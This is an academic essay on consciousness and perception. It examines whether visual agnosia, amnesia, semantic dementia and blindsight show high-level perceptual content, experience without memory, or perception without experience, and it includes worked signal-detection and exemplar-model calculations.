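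Conservatives can accept that the patient's experience has changed but attribute the change to something else. Michael Tye, for example, says that French sounds different once you understand it, partly because you hear where words begin and end, and partly because you have feelings of familiarity and other reactions that you didn't have before. Bayne thinks such low-level differences won't explain every case. If you suddenly realise that something you're peering at in poor light is a dog, he sees no reason why its shape or colour must look different afterwards.

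Feelings of familiarity are harder for Bayne to rule out. A comb presumably feels familiar when you recognise it, and a patient who no longer has that feeling has lost an experience. But the comb may still look the same to him. His good copying shows that he still sees shapes accurately, but not whether the missing experience was visual.

A conservative can also reject premise 1 and say that the patient has lost only the ability to form beliefs about what he sees. On Tye's account, visual recognition consists of how the thing looks and a belief based on that. Bayne argues that if this were right, a patient who was told he was looking at a pipe, and believed it, would then recognise the pipe.

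When Rubens and Benson told their patient what an object was, he would usually nod and say, "Yes, I see it now." He could often point out its parts, such as the stem and bowl of a pipe. But when they asked what he would say if it wasn't really a pipe, he answered that he would take their word for it. He never wavered like this about things he had identified by touch or sound.

Bayne concludes that recognising a pipe takes more than seeing its shape and believing that it is a pipe. Tye can reply that the patient's belief was based on what the doctors said, not on how the pipe looked. Bayne answers by imagining a patient whose brain damage makes him believe that anything he looks at is a pipe. It seems doubtful that this would make things look like pipes to him. But seeing a pipe would cause this patient's belief without giving him a reason for it, and Tye could require that the belief be based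 on the particular look of the pipe.

Tye also argues, without relying on evidence from patients, that being a tiger isn't part of how anything looks. Other animals might look exactly like tigers, and if you saw one, you wouldn't be misperceiving it. Bayne replies that the same reasoning would apply to colours. In another possible world, a different property might look exactly the way yellow looks to us, but it wouldn't follow that we don't see yellow.

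Bayne thinks the two sides understand Teuber's phrase differently. A percept can stay normal without its meaning if the meaning is something added to it, but not if the meaning is part of it. Bayne thinks the second description is closer to what it would be like to have agnosia, but the patient's test results don't show this, and a conservative has no reason to accept it.

### Block's version of the argument

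Block accepts Bayne's conclusion but thinks the argument for it relies too much on what we suppose the patient's experience is like. He cites Robert Briscoe's complaint that conservatives will find the argument question-begging, because they will say that the patient has lost the ability to recognise things but has not lost any experience that went with it. So Block divides the argument into two steps and leaves experience out of the first.

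The first step is to show that vision represents some high-level properties. Patients with associative agnosia perceive low-level properties and group them into shapes, but fail to see what kind of thing they are looking at. Block thinks they have lost high-level perception, so people without agnosia must have it.

The second step is to argue that these representations can be conscious. Neuroscientists agree that activity in a brain area called MT+ is part of the basis for experiencing motion, but disagree about what else has to happen. Some think the information has to be broadcast widely across the brain, while others, including Block, think that feedback within the visual areas is enough under the right background conditions. Block argues that the extra condition, whatever it is, should apply equally to the area that represents faces. A theory that allows for conscious experience of motion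 should therefore also allow for conscious experience of something as a face.

Jesse Prinz's theory is an exception, because it allows only intermediate-level representations to be conscious. Block objects that Prinz simply stipulates this. *The Reach of Phenomenal Content* points out that, on Prinz's view, an experience can represent an apple as an apple without this affecting how the apple looks. Prinz can therefore accept Block's first step and reject the second.

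Block's own view of what vision represents also raises a problem for the first step. He doubts that we see baseball bats or CD cases as such, although we can tell what they are by looking. He thinks we probably see their shape, colour and texture and judge what the objects are. The same may be true of stethoscopes and can openers. If so, Rubens and Benson's patient may have lost the link between seeing a shape and knowing what has that shape, rather than a kind of perception.

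Block's argument works better for faces, which he thinks we do see as faces. People with prosopagnosia, such as LH, can't recognise faces by sight, but they may still process more than they realise. *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (Schacter, 1990) describes a severely affected patient whose skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, rose more for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones, though none seemed familiar to him. Another patient couldn't say which faces were familiar, but was quicker to judge whether two faces were the same when they were familiar. Schacter suggests that in such cases the knowledge may survive but be cut off from whatever makes us aware of it. These patients have lost conscious recognition but kept some of the high-level processing behind it.

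Block could reply that people with prosopagnosia have trouble telling whose face it is, whereas his claim is that we see faces as faces. But most of them know that they are looking at a face, so they haven't lost the kind of perception he is arguing for. Block also mentions a geologist with a degenerative brain disease who couldn't recognise the digits 2 to 9. The geologist could still read letters and do mental arithmetic, and he invented new symbols so that he could keep working. He said the digits looked like a tangle of lines, which suggests that he had trouble seeing their shapes. A better case for Block would be someone who could copy a face accurately without seeing that it was one.

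## Experience without semantic or episodic memory

Patients with semantic dementia no longer know what many things are, but in the early stages they can often remember what they did yesterday. Amnesic patients tend to have the opposite problem, and may know what a duck is but forget within minutes that anyone showed them a picture of one. If experience depends on either kind of memory, patients who have lost that kind should also have lost some of their experience.

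### Three kinds of memory and three kinds of consciousness

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. In *Memory and Consciousness* (1985) he set procedural memory, which holds skills and habits, beside them and matched each with a kind of consciousness:

| Memory system | Example | Kind of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Being able to ride a bicycle | Anoetic (not knowing) |
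| Semantic | Knowing that bicycles have two wheels | Noetic (knowing) |
| Episodic | Remembering the day you fell off one | Autonoetic (self-knowing) |

Noetic consciousness lets you think about things that aren't in front of you. Autonoetic consciousness makes you aware of yourself as someone with a past and a future, and Tulving thought it gives remembering its distinctive feel.

Tulving (2002) argues in *Episodic Memory* that the episodic system grew out of the semantic one and can't work without it. Some patients with semantic dementia remember what happened yesterday, which is hard to reconcile with this view, although they still have some factual knowledge for episodic memory to draw on.

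Tulving's main evidence in 1985 was an amnesic man he called N.N., whom De Brigard's *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* identifies as Kent Cochrane. Other researchers call him K.C. Cochrane, born in 1951, suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident at 30. Afterwards he could still hold a conversation and play chess. He knew where his family had a summer cottage, but he couldn't remember ever visiting it. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he said his mind was blank. He compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room.

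Tulving concluded that N.N. had lost autonoetic consciousness but kept the noetic and anoetic kinds. N.N. had clearly not lost all experience, since he could describe what it was like to find nothing there when he tried to think about tomorrow.

De Brigard points out that the accident also left him apathetic, without a sense of smell and blind in half of his visual field, and that a post-mortem found damage in many parts of his brain. This makes him poor evidence that autonoetic consciousness can disappear on its own. The wider damage does not weaken the case that experience can survive without episodic memory, because he had experiences despite it. But he still knew a great many facts, so his consciousness was not only anoetic.

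### Whether anoetic consciousness is a kind of experience

Tulving said that creatures with only anoetic consciousness are conscious in the sense that they can perceive their present surroundings, represent them internally and respond to them. It isn't clear that these abilities require experience. Someone who thinks a thermostat represents the temperature could say much the same about it, unless "perceive" already implies experience.

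Tulving was writing about living organisms and may have assumed that they feel something. In 2002 he wrote that animals have minds and are conscious of their world, even though they can't mentally travel back in time as people do. But he also argued in the same article that behaviour and conscious experience need not go together. A person can pick out the right word in a memory test because she remembers seeing it, because she merely knows it was on the list, or without any awareness of having met it before. If the same response can come from such different states, we can't tell from a creature's responses to its surroundings whether it has experiences.

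The link with procedural memory makes the term harder to interpret. While cycling, you see the road and feel the wind, but these don't seem to be experiences of the stored skill that keeps you upright. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, add that the skill of balancing on a bicycle is neither true nor false. If so, procedural memory doesn't represent the world as being any particular way, and it seems an unlikely source of non-conceptual content.

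Priming is more promising. After seeing a word or a picture once, people identify it more easily the next time, even if they are amnesic and don't remember the first time. *Priming and Human Memory Systems* attributes this to a perceptual representation system that appears early in development and is "pre-semantic", meaning that it records how a thing looked or sounded but not what it meant. A record of a shape can be accurate or inaccurate, so it could have non-conceptual content. But a stored record is not an experience, just as a belief someone holds during dreamless sleep is not an experience.

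### Vandekerckhove and Panksepp on feeling before knowing

Vandekerckhove, Bulnes and Panksepp (2014), in *The Emergence of Primary Anoetic Consciousness in Episodic Memory*, use "anoetic consciousness" to mean simple emotional feelings, bodily feelings such as hunger and thirst, and the bare experience of seeing or hearing what is there. They think a creature can have all of these without reflecting on them or knowing anything about their causes. Knowledge comes later, as the creature learns which things in the world go with which feelings. Adults still have anoetic experiences, but mostly in the background, like the vague sense of familiarity you have among people you know.

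They trace these experiences to structures below the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When researchers electrically stimulate certain areas below an animal's cortex, the animal shows emotional behaviour and treats the stimulation as a reward or a punishment.
2. People commonly report distinct emotional feelings when doctors stimulate these systems in their brains.
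3. So the animals probably have feelings too.
4. Animals without a cortex, and children born with almost none, still respond to their surroundings in emotional and perceptual ways.
5. So having feelings and simple perceptual experiences doesn't require the cortex, or the knowledge that depends on it.

Step 3 is a reasonable argument from analogy, but step 5 is more doubtful. The people who reported feelings had a working cortex, and the stimulation may have produced those feelings only because its effects spread there. The children in step 4 have no cortex and can't tell us what they feel, so we can only observe their behaviour.

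In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues described children with almost no cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers and seemed to prefer some music. Structures below the cortex also help to produce facial expressions, so someone who thinks that feelings require a cortex can explain such a child's smile at her mother without accepting the natural interpretation that she is pleased to see her.

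Vandekerckhove and colleagues also cite a study in which botulinum toxin weakened people's frown muscles. When these people imitated emotional expressions, the left amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, was less active than usual. Vandekerckhove and colleagues take this to show that signals from the body shape our background feelings. But the study's evidence was about brain activity, so the conclusion about feelings depends on the two changing together.

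Other evidence comes from people who respond to things they say they didn't perceive. Emotional words that appear too briefly for anyone to detect can change a person's mood. Patients with neglect, who usually have damage to the right parietal lobe, don't notice things on their left, but those things can still influence what they do notice. Vandekerckhove and colleagues suggest that such people may have experiences they aren't aware of having. That is possible, but we would expect the same results if the brain processed these things without any experience.

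Even if anoetic feelings exist, some may not have content. Vandekerckhove and colleagues say that these feelings have no explicit object, unlike being angry about something. A vague unease that isn't about anything doesn't seem to be accurate or inaccurate. It would be an experience without concepts, but not an example of non-conceptual content. Simply seeing a patch of light would be a better example.

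### Learning a category without remembering its members

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested whether amnesic patients could learn a new category. They used a dot-pattern method that Michael Posner and Steven Keele had introduced in 1968. One random arrangement of dots serves as the prototype, and moving each dot a little produces other members of the category.

The patients and a group of healthy people looked at 40 of these patterns, one after another. The experimenters told them only afterwards that the patterns all belonged to one category. They then saw new patterns from the category mixed with random ones, and had to say which belonged. Both groups were right roughly three times in five, and the patients weren't reliably worse. But the patients were much worse than the healthy group at recognising particular patterns they had seen before.

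Two years later Squire and Knowlton reported a more extreme case, E.P., whose amnesia was so severe that he couldn't recognise a single dot pattern after seeing it 40 times in a row, which healthy people found easy. Yet he classified new patterns about as well as they did. Squire and Knowlton concluded that the brain learns categories with a different system from the one it uses to remember individual things.

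Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki argued in 1998 that one memory system could explain the results from 1993. In their model, people store the patterns they see and compare each new one with all of them. The new pattern's familiarity, F, is the sum of e^(−c × d) over all stored patterns, where d is how different the new pattern is from a stored one and c is how sharply the person's memory distinguishes patterns. The probability of answering "yes" is F/(F + k), where k sets how familiar a pattern must be for the person to accept it. In the model, amnesia lowers c, which makes patterns harder to tell apart.

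To see how this works, suppose that people see 40 patterns from one category, and that each new member is at a distance of 3 from all of them, while each random pattern is at a distance of 4. For the recognition test, suppose they see five unrelated patterns eight times each. An old pattern then matches eight stored copies exactly and is at a distance of 4 from the other 32, while a new pattern is at a distance of 4 from all 40. If we choose k so that wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers are equally likely, people give the right answer this often:

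| | Healthy memory (c = 1) | Amnesia (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a pattern belongs to the category | 62% | 56% |
| Deciding whether one has seen a pattern before | 77% | 60% |

I made up these distances, but they show how the same memory loss can impair recognition more than classification. Recognising an old pattern requires a close match with a stored one, while classifying a new pattern requires only a rough resemblance to many stored patterns. A difference of six percentage points is also easy to miss with only a few patients.

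In this model, memory contains no representation of the category. A person who sorted the patterns this way would not have extracted a category in Dretske's sense, and neither would an infant whose colour vision merely favoured typical shades. So sorting the dot patterns correctly doesn't show that the patients represented the category as such.

E.P.'s performance is harder to explain with the model. If he recognised nothing at all, his value of c must have been close to zero. Every pattern would then have seemed equally familiar to him, and his classifications would have been guesses too.

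Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery offered a different explanation in 1999. They told students that dot patterns had flashed past during an earlier task, too fast to see, when in fact none had. The students then judged which patterns in a new set belonged to the same category as the supposed earlier ones, and they did better than chance.

They could do this because the category members in the test looked like one another and the random patterns didn't, so anyone who kept the last few patterns in mind could notice a group forming. E.P. could have done the same, since amnesic patients can usually hold things in mind for a short time. He may still have learned something from the 40 training patterns, but his scores alone can't show that he did.

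Palmeri and Flanery's explanation fits less well with another experiment by Knowlton, Squire and Mark Gluck, published in 1994. People predicted rain or sunshine from cards with different shapes on them. Each card made one kind of weather more likely, and after each guess people learned whether they were right. Amnesic patients at first improved about as fast as healthy people. They couldn't have worked out which cards made rain more likely just by comparing them, so they must have kept something from earlier trials. But they may have used simple conscious strategies, such as finding one card that was a good guide.

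Whichever explanation is right, nobody doubts that E.P. saw the dots. He was awake, understood the instructions and presumably knew what dots were. The reason to think he had experiences is that he could talk about what he saw like anyone else, not that he could sort it. His case shows that a person can have experiences, and perhaps learn from them, without being able to remember them as events, but it doesn't show that someone could have experiences with no factual knowledge at all.

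Patients with semantic dementia lose the knowledge that E.P. kept, but they lose all of it only very late, if ever, and by then they can no longer tell us much about their experience. So none of these patients is a clear case of anoetic consciousness on its own.

### The memory theory of consciousness

Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, think experience and episodic memory are much more closely connected. They argue that consciousness first evolved as part of episodic memory, so that we could store events and later recombine them to imagine what might happen next. It took on other uses, such as solving problems, only afterwards. They also think that we only ever experience the world as a memory, perhaps half a second old.

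Budson and colleagues' evidence includes cases in which a later event changes how an earlier one seems. If a red disc appears for 40 milliseconds and a green disc then replaces it for another 40, people see one yellow disc. If someone taps you several times on the wrist, then near the elbow and then near the shoulder, you may feel the taps hopping up your arm, including at places nobody touched. The brain can't place a tap between wrist and elbow until the elbow taps arrive. They say this can be explained if the experience is a memory that the brain puts together afterwards.

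Budson and colleagues explain in the same way how you can count a clock's strokes even though you only noticed them at the last one. Block would probably say, as he does of the pneumatic drill, that you experienced the earlier strokes but had no access to them. Budson and colleagues reply that an experience your conscious mind can't access would be an unconscious conscious experience, which makes no sense to them. Block would deny this, because he doesn't define experience in terms of access.

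Amnesic patients look like a problem for this theory. Budson and colleagues admit that damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for episodic memory, doesn't seem to disrupt consciousness "in the ordinary sense of the term". But they point out that such patients struggle to see subtle differences between scenes, imagine the future and update their sense of who they are. They also suspect that someone born without a hippocampus would not have normal consciousness. There is little evidence for this so far, since people whose hippocampus was partly damaged around birth show no obvious impairment of consciousness.

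Patients with these losses still have experiences, although the losses affect what they experience. For example, a man who can't picture next summer can still enjoy the current one. Budson and colleagues can accept this, because their "conscious memory system" includes sensory, working and semantic memory as well as episodic memory. They think each region of the cortex can support its own sort of consciousness, so E.P.'s visual areas could have let him see the dots.

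The theory is therefore compatible with the patient cases, but only because it defines memory so broadly. It counts both holding on to a sight for half a second and remembering last summer, which are very different. The illusions suggest at most that experience needs the first kind of memory, which patients can keep after losing the second. What consciousness originally evolved for matters little here, because a trait's present use need not depend on its original function. Feathers, for example, may have evolved for warmth, but birds now also use them to fly.

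Budson and colleagues disagree more directly with Vandekerckhove and Panksepp about the cortex. They accept that nobody can be conscious without the structures beneath the cortex, but deny that those structures have the right wiring to produce experience. They give little argument for this beyond citing patients who lose particular kinds of awareness after damage to particular parts of the cortex. These cases show that normal visual experience needs the visual cortex, but not that a creature with no cortex feels nothing when it is hungry.

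### Doubts about autonoetic consciousness

De Brigard questions whether autonoetic consciousness is a single thing that psychologists can measure. Tulving at first described it as what distinguishes remembering from other states, including imagining, but he also said that people need it to imagine their own future. In a 2007 study by Demis Hassabis and colleagues, five patients with hippocampal damage had trouble imagining new scenes even when the scenes weren't set in the past or the future, which suggests that time isn't the important factor.

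Tulving tried to measure autonoetic consciousness by asking people whether they "remembered" a word from a list or just "knew" that it had been there. In his experiments, people said "remember" more often about words they had recalled without hints. De Brigard replies that a single scale, from weak memories to strong ones, can explain such results. He also cites a 2020 study by Sharda Umanath and Jennifer Coane, who found that ordinary people don't use the two words as Tulving did. Only memory researchers came close, presumably because they had read his work.

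De Brigard then argues that people can have episodic memories without autonoetic consciousness. After a cycling accident, one man, R.B., could recall particular events from his life but didn't feel that they had happened to him. De Brigard warns that nobody has published a proper clinical assessment of R.B. Better evidence comes from people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images. Their memories feel much less vivid than other people's, but these people do about as well on many memory tests. If De Brigard is right, a memory system can function without the kind of consciousness that Tulving assigned to it, so we have less reason to assume that procedural memory comes with its own kind of consciousness.

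De Brigard also offers young children as an example of episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness. Tulving thought that children under about four don't yet have a working episodic memory, but in one study 18-month-olds looked at the part of a screen where a mean-looking character had appeared the day before. De Brigard suggests that episodic memory may develop before autonoetic consciousness. In a footnote, though, he says that as a father of two he finds it hard to believe that his children felt no warmth or intimacy when they went straight to where they had buried a toy the day before. If they did feel it, Tulving was wrong about the age of four, but young children are no longer an example of episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness.

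## Sorting stimuli without experiencing them

The amnesic patient E.P. saw the dot patterns he sorted, even though he soon forgot them. Blindsight patients seem to sort things they don't see at all, which suggests an argument:

1. A blindsight patient can tell horizontal lines from vertical ones in the blind part of his visual field.
2. He can do so because a state of his visual system represents which way the line runs.
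3. His concepts don't help to fix what that state represents, so its content is non-conceptual.
4. He has no experience of the line.
5. So a person can sort stimuli, and be in states that represent them non-conceptually, without experiencing them.

The pupil reflex shows that sorting isn't enough for experience, but it is doubtful whether the reflex represents anything. When a blindsight patient is asked about a line, he chooses his answer, and the choice seems to depend on what his visual system represents. Most critics of the argument say he has some experience of the line. Some of the evidence also makes it less clear what his visual system represents.

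### Blindsight in people and monkeys

In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., a man with damage to his right primary visual cortex. He said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. When the researchers put stimuli there and made him guess, he could tell Xs from Os and lines at one angle from lines at another. The philosopher Ian Phillips writes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that D.B. sometimes had a "feeling" that the stimulus was smooth (the O) or jagged (the X).

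Weiskrantz later concluded that D.B. couldn't perceive shapes, even though he could sort Xs from Os by guessing. His guesses fell to chance when the lines in two figures ran in the same directions. For example, he couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. So he probably sorted Xs from Os without representing either shape.

Researchers have studied another patient, G.Y., more than anyone else with the condition. He lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident when he was eight. In a 1997 experiment by Robert Kentridge and colleagues, a black disc flashed in one of two short intervals, and G.Y. had to say which. At one place in his blind field he was right on 98 trials out of 100, but he reported being aware of the disc on only 65. He was therefore right on at least 33 of the 35 trials where he reported no awareness.

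Monkeys can't describe what they see, but they also don't know what experimenters hope to find. *Roots of blindsight* recounts how researchers gradually learned that monkeys keep some visual abilities even after losing the primary visual cortex on both sides. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys that had lost it on one side. In one task a light came on in every trial, and the monkeys could touch the right place even when the light was in the affected half of the visual field. In another task the monkeys had learned to touch a separate panel on trials with no light. When a light appeared in the affected half, they usually touched this panel, as if there had been no light.

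We would expect this if the monkeys had no experience of the light. But they had learned to tell lights from blanks using normal vision, so a very faint or strange impression might have seemed to them more like a blank than like the lights they were used to.

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey tried to measure awareness by asking G.Y. to bet on his answers. He said whether a stimulus was there, then chose a high or low stake. He was right on 70% of trials but bet well on only 48%. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he wasn't aware of the information he was using.

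Phillips points out that G.Y. could have bet perfectly without any awareness by choosing the high stake every time. If you win or lose whatever you stake and are right 70% of the time, you gain 40p on average for each pound you bet. Even if you were only guessing, you would expect to break even. So low bets may show only that G.Y. was unsure of himself and disliked losing money.

In 2008, Persaud and Cowey showed G.Y. a striped pattern in either the upper or the lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where it had not appeared. With high-contrast patterns, he wrongly named the pattern's location 62% of the time, almost as often as he named it when asked where the pattern was (64%). In his sighted field, he got better at this task as contrast increased. These results seem to suggest that the pattern in his blind field influenced his answers without his being aware of it.

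Phillips offers another explanation. Suppose G.Y. followed the rule "choose the side that stands out more, unless I actually see the pattern, and then choose the other side". If he rarely counted himself as seeing anything in his blind field, he would make these mistakes. Phillips also asks why information that G.Y. could use for a slow, deliberate choice should be unavailable when the instructions change.

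### Saying no and guessing right

Phillips's explanation relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to say it is there. The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal signal. The signal tends to be stronger when there is a stimulus, but random noise makes its strength vary from trial to trial. A person says "yes" when the signal passes a cut-off.

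Two numbers describe the person's performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average signal with a stimulus and the average signal without one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between those averages. A high c means the person says "yes" only when the signal is very strong.

If the signals follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, and Φ(x) is the share of that distribution lying below x standard deviations above its mean, then the person will:

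- say "yes" on a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the trials with a stimulus
- say "yes" on a share Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the trials without one
- be right on a share Φ(d′/√2) of two-alternative forced choices.

In a forced choice, the person has to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus. She can pick the one with the stronger signal, so the cut-off makes no difference. The factor of √2 arises because she judges from two noisy signals instead of one.

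With d′ = 1.5 and c = 1.5, the cut-off is 2.25 standard deviations above the average signal without a stimulus. Suppose the signal is 0.3 in one interval and 1.6 in the other, which contains the stimulus. Asked about each interval separately, she would say "no" both times. Made to choose, she would pick the right one. Over many trials, changing only the criterion gives these results:

| Criterion (c) | "Yes" with a stimulus | "Yes" without a stimulus | Forced choices right |
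|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 7% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 1% | 86% |
| 1.87 | 13% | 0.4% | 86% |

A person with the strictest criterion here would deny seeing the stimulus on almost nine trials out of ten but still choose correctly far more often than chance. In 1998, Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y.'s criterion was about 1.87 when he had to say yes or no, but close to zero when he had to choose between two intervals.

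In a published debate, Phillips and Block discuss how this "problem of the criterion" cast doubt on early experiments on unconscious perception. John Campion and colleagues applied it to blindsight in 1983, suggesting that patients might have poor conscious vision and a strict criterion for reporting it.

The calculation doesn't show which signals the person experiences. The table would be the same whether she experiences all of them faintly and reports only the strongest, or signals below the cut-off produce no experience.

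### Phillips's case for degraded experience

Phillips believes that blindsight patients do experience the stimuli they can discriminate, but in such an abnormal way that they are reluctant to call it seeing. If so, they should report more awareness when the question makes it easier to admit. Stoerig and Erhardt Barth found this in 2001. They flashed bright white spots in G.Y.'s blind field and told him to press a button when he *saw* something. He hardly ever pressed it, but when they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded over large parts of the same area.

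Morten Overgaard and colleagues reported a similar result in 2008 with a woman known as G.R., who denied awareness when she could answer only yes or no. When they gave her four options, from no experience to a clear one, she seemed to perform above chance only when she reported at least a vague experience.

Some of G.Y.'s remarks also sound like descriptions of experience. He compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background, and to "a mouse under a blanket". He once said his awareness of a faint stimulus should score "minus one or minus two". Nobody can be less than completely unaware, so Phillips infers that what G.Y. called unawareness was sometimes very dim awareness.

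G.Y. may have experienced something quite different from what the experimenters wanted him to sort. In 2010 Iona Alexander and Cowey found that he could tell red patches from blue ones 92% of the time. But when he kept his eyes closed until after the patch had appeared, his score fell to 48%, no better than guessing. Apparently he needed the sudden change when the patch came on. Alexander and Cowey concluded that he detected events that stood out to different degrees, rather than colours.

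Something similar may happen when you hear a smoke alarm through a wall, but not well enough to recognise it. You might learn that a stronger thump means the alarm upstairs and a weaker one the alarm next door, without hearing either as an alarm. On Phillips's view, G.Y. experienced something when he sorted the patches, but he didn't experience red or blue. His visual system still responded to wavelength, because wavelength helped determine how much a patch stood out. But if only this information reached the stage that guided his answer, the patch wasn't represented as red at that stage.

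So even if Phillips is right, a person can sort stimuli by colour without experiencing their colours. This conclusion is weaker than the original argument's, because it doesn't show that G.Y.'s visual system represented red without his experiencing it.

In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, Phillips (2021) argues that we should start by assuming that all perception is conscious. He thinks a theory with one conscious signal and a variable criterion is simpler than one with separate conscious and unconscious signals. But simplicity counts in its favour only if the single signal explains the results, and his critics dispute that it does.

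### Michel and Lau's reply

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that G.Y. was sometimes aware of stimuli in his blind field, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. They think the case for unconscious perception is much stronger when the stimulus is faint and either still or slow-moving. They also think it isn't enough for Phillips to find some experience in the blind field, because a vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient knew which way a line ran.

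They make this point about a patient, S.L., whom Phillips cites to support his view. When Chiara Mazzi and colleagues tested S.L. in 2016, she too reported more awareness with a four-point scale than with two options. But in four of the five tasks she did no better than chance and still reported awareness more than half the time, so whatever she was aware of wasn't the feature she had to identify. Patients may also learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as a movement of their own eyes, and report those.

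Michel and Lau's main evidence comes from a 2011 study in which Persaud and colleagues used weaker stimuli in G.Y.'s sighted field, so that he could tell them apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind one. Tiredness or a cautious personality can't easily explain the difference, because the same man did the same task in both fields. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, but his high bets there were a poorer guide to when he was right. So he seemed to know that he was doing well in general without knowing which answers were correct.

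Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A colour-blind person may recognise a red traffic light by the position of the lit lamp, while someone who can't see shapes may recognise it by its colour. Similarly, G.Y. might have used different experiences on each side and set a stricter standard for reporting the unfamiliar ones.

Michel and Lau ask why, if G.Y. had unfamiliar experiences in his blind field, he never learned to make better use of them. People can learn to use very unusual experiences, such as those from devices that turn images into touch. G.Y. had lived with his blind field since childhood and taken part in many experiments, yet he still couldn't tell on a given trial whether he was right. This is a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the whole explanation, though some experiences may be too faint for practice to help.

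The two sides also disagree about what a strict criterion does. Phillips thinks it affects what patients report. Michel and Lau suggest there is also a perceptual criterion, which a signal must pass before it produces any experience. For example, the cells in your brain that respond to elephants presumably fire now and then when there is no elephant, but you don't experience a faint elephant each time.

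Some experiments suggest that a change in measured criterion can come from perception, not just from a decision about what to report. Miaomiao Jin and Lindsey Glickfeld (2019) used light to alter the activity of cells in the visual cortex of mice. This raised or lowered the mice's readiness to respond, with little change in sensitivity. The researchers did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, so the mice could hardly have been changing their strategy. This shows that early vision can shift the criterion, but we can't infer from it what the mice experienced.

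In most people, the same sensitivity explains both yes-or-no answers and forced choices, once one allows for a factor of √2. Azzopardi and Cowey found in 1997 that G.Y. did better on forced choices than his yes-or-no answers predicted, but only with stationary stimuli. They later suggested that his criterion varied from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1.5 will be measured as 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, from his yes-or-no answers. His forced choices won't be affected, because they don't use a criterion.

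Phillips accepts this explanation. He thinks G.Y. had trouble keeping his criterion steady because people with blindsight rarely use their blind field in everyday life. Michel and Lau object that his criterion was steady enough for moving stimuli, and nobody has shown that he used his blind field more often to detect motion. They suggest that he could keep it steady only when he experienced the stimulus, because otherwise he had nothing to base it on. Their explanation fits the difference between moving and stationary stimuli better, but it assumes that a steady criterion depends on conscious experience.

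Michel and Lau add that if every shift in the criterion were only a change in reporting, two people equally sensitive to a stimulus could never differ in awareness. Phillips's theory would then be true whatever the experiments found. But it would be equally wrong to assume that experience is missing whenever someone denies awareness. G.Y.'s answers about the white spots changed when only the wording did, so at least some of his denials must have depended on what he was willing to call seeing.

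Blindsight is therefore some evidence that people can represent things without experiencing them, especially when the stimuli are faint and stationary, but it doesn't establish this. The colour experiments show that a patient's correct answers may be weak evidence of what his visual system represents.

### Priming by an unseen category

Experiments on people with normal sight can use a stricter test, in which people must both say they didn't see a word and fail a forced choice about it. Schacter (1992), in *Implicit knowledge*, describes how people recognise the word "table" faster if "chair" has just flashed up, even when another pattern follows "chair" so quickly that they say they didn't notice it. He quotes Philip Merikle's remark that evidence for perception without awareness is "either overwhelming or nonexistent", depending on how one measures awareness. There is plenty of evidence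 if we believe people who say they saw nothing, but when Schacter was writing there was much less if they also had to fail the forced choice.

Blindsight can't pass this stricter test, because people with blindsight do well on forced choices. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues used a version of the test in 1998. People pressed one key if a number on a screen was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, a different number appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters. People answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. In separate tests, they couldn't reliably tell whether a hidden number had appeared, or distinguish a hidden number from a meaningless string.

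In 2001, Lionel Naccache and Dehaene found that hidden numbers sped up people's answers even when those numbers had never appeared visibly. People had no chance to get used to pressing a particular key for these numbers, so their brains seem to have classified them by size.

This result is better evidence than blindsight that people can classify a stimulus without experiencing it, but a test of awareness with few trials may miss a slight ability to see the numbers. It also isn't a clear case of non-conceptual content. Knowing that 2 is less than 5 presumably involves concepts of number, so these people may have applied concepts to numbers they didn't experience.

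*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many common procedures make it too hard for perception to count as unconscious. Requiring people to fail forced choices has that effect because it rules out in advance any unconscious perception good enough to help someone guess, which is what most researchers think happens in blindsight.

### Superblindsight

A blindsight patient's correct guess doesn't count as access in Block's sense. Block bases one explanation of such guesses on an earlier model of Schacter's. In this explanation, the part of the visual system that registers the line has lost its connection to the systems responsible for experience and reasoning, but can still affect the answer directly when the choice is simple.

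The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) contrasts Block's "rational" access with a broader, intentional kind, which requires only that a state can guide goal-directed behaviour. G.Y.'s guesses would count as access in this sense.

Block imagines a superblindsighter who simply knows when there is an X in his blind field. This person has access even in the strict sense. Block grants that the thought that there is an X may be conscious, but he takes the perceptual state behind it to lack any phenomenal character, even though its content is available for reasoning.

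If anyone like this existed, representing something and being able to use the information freely wouldn't be enough for experience. The closest candidate Block considers is Helen, a monkey that Nicholas Humphrey studied. She had lost nearly all of her visual cortex, yet she could sometimes act almost normally without prompting. But some of that cortex remained, and nobody controlled where images fell on her retina, so she may simply have seen what was in front of her.

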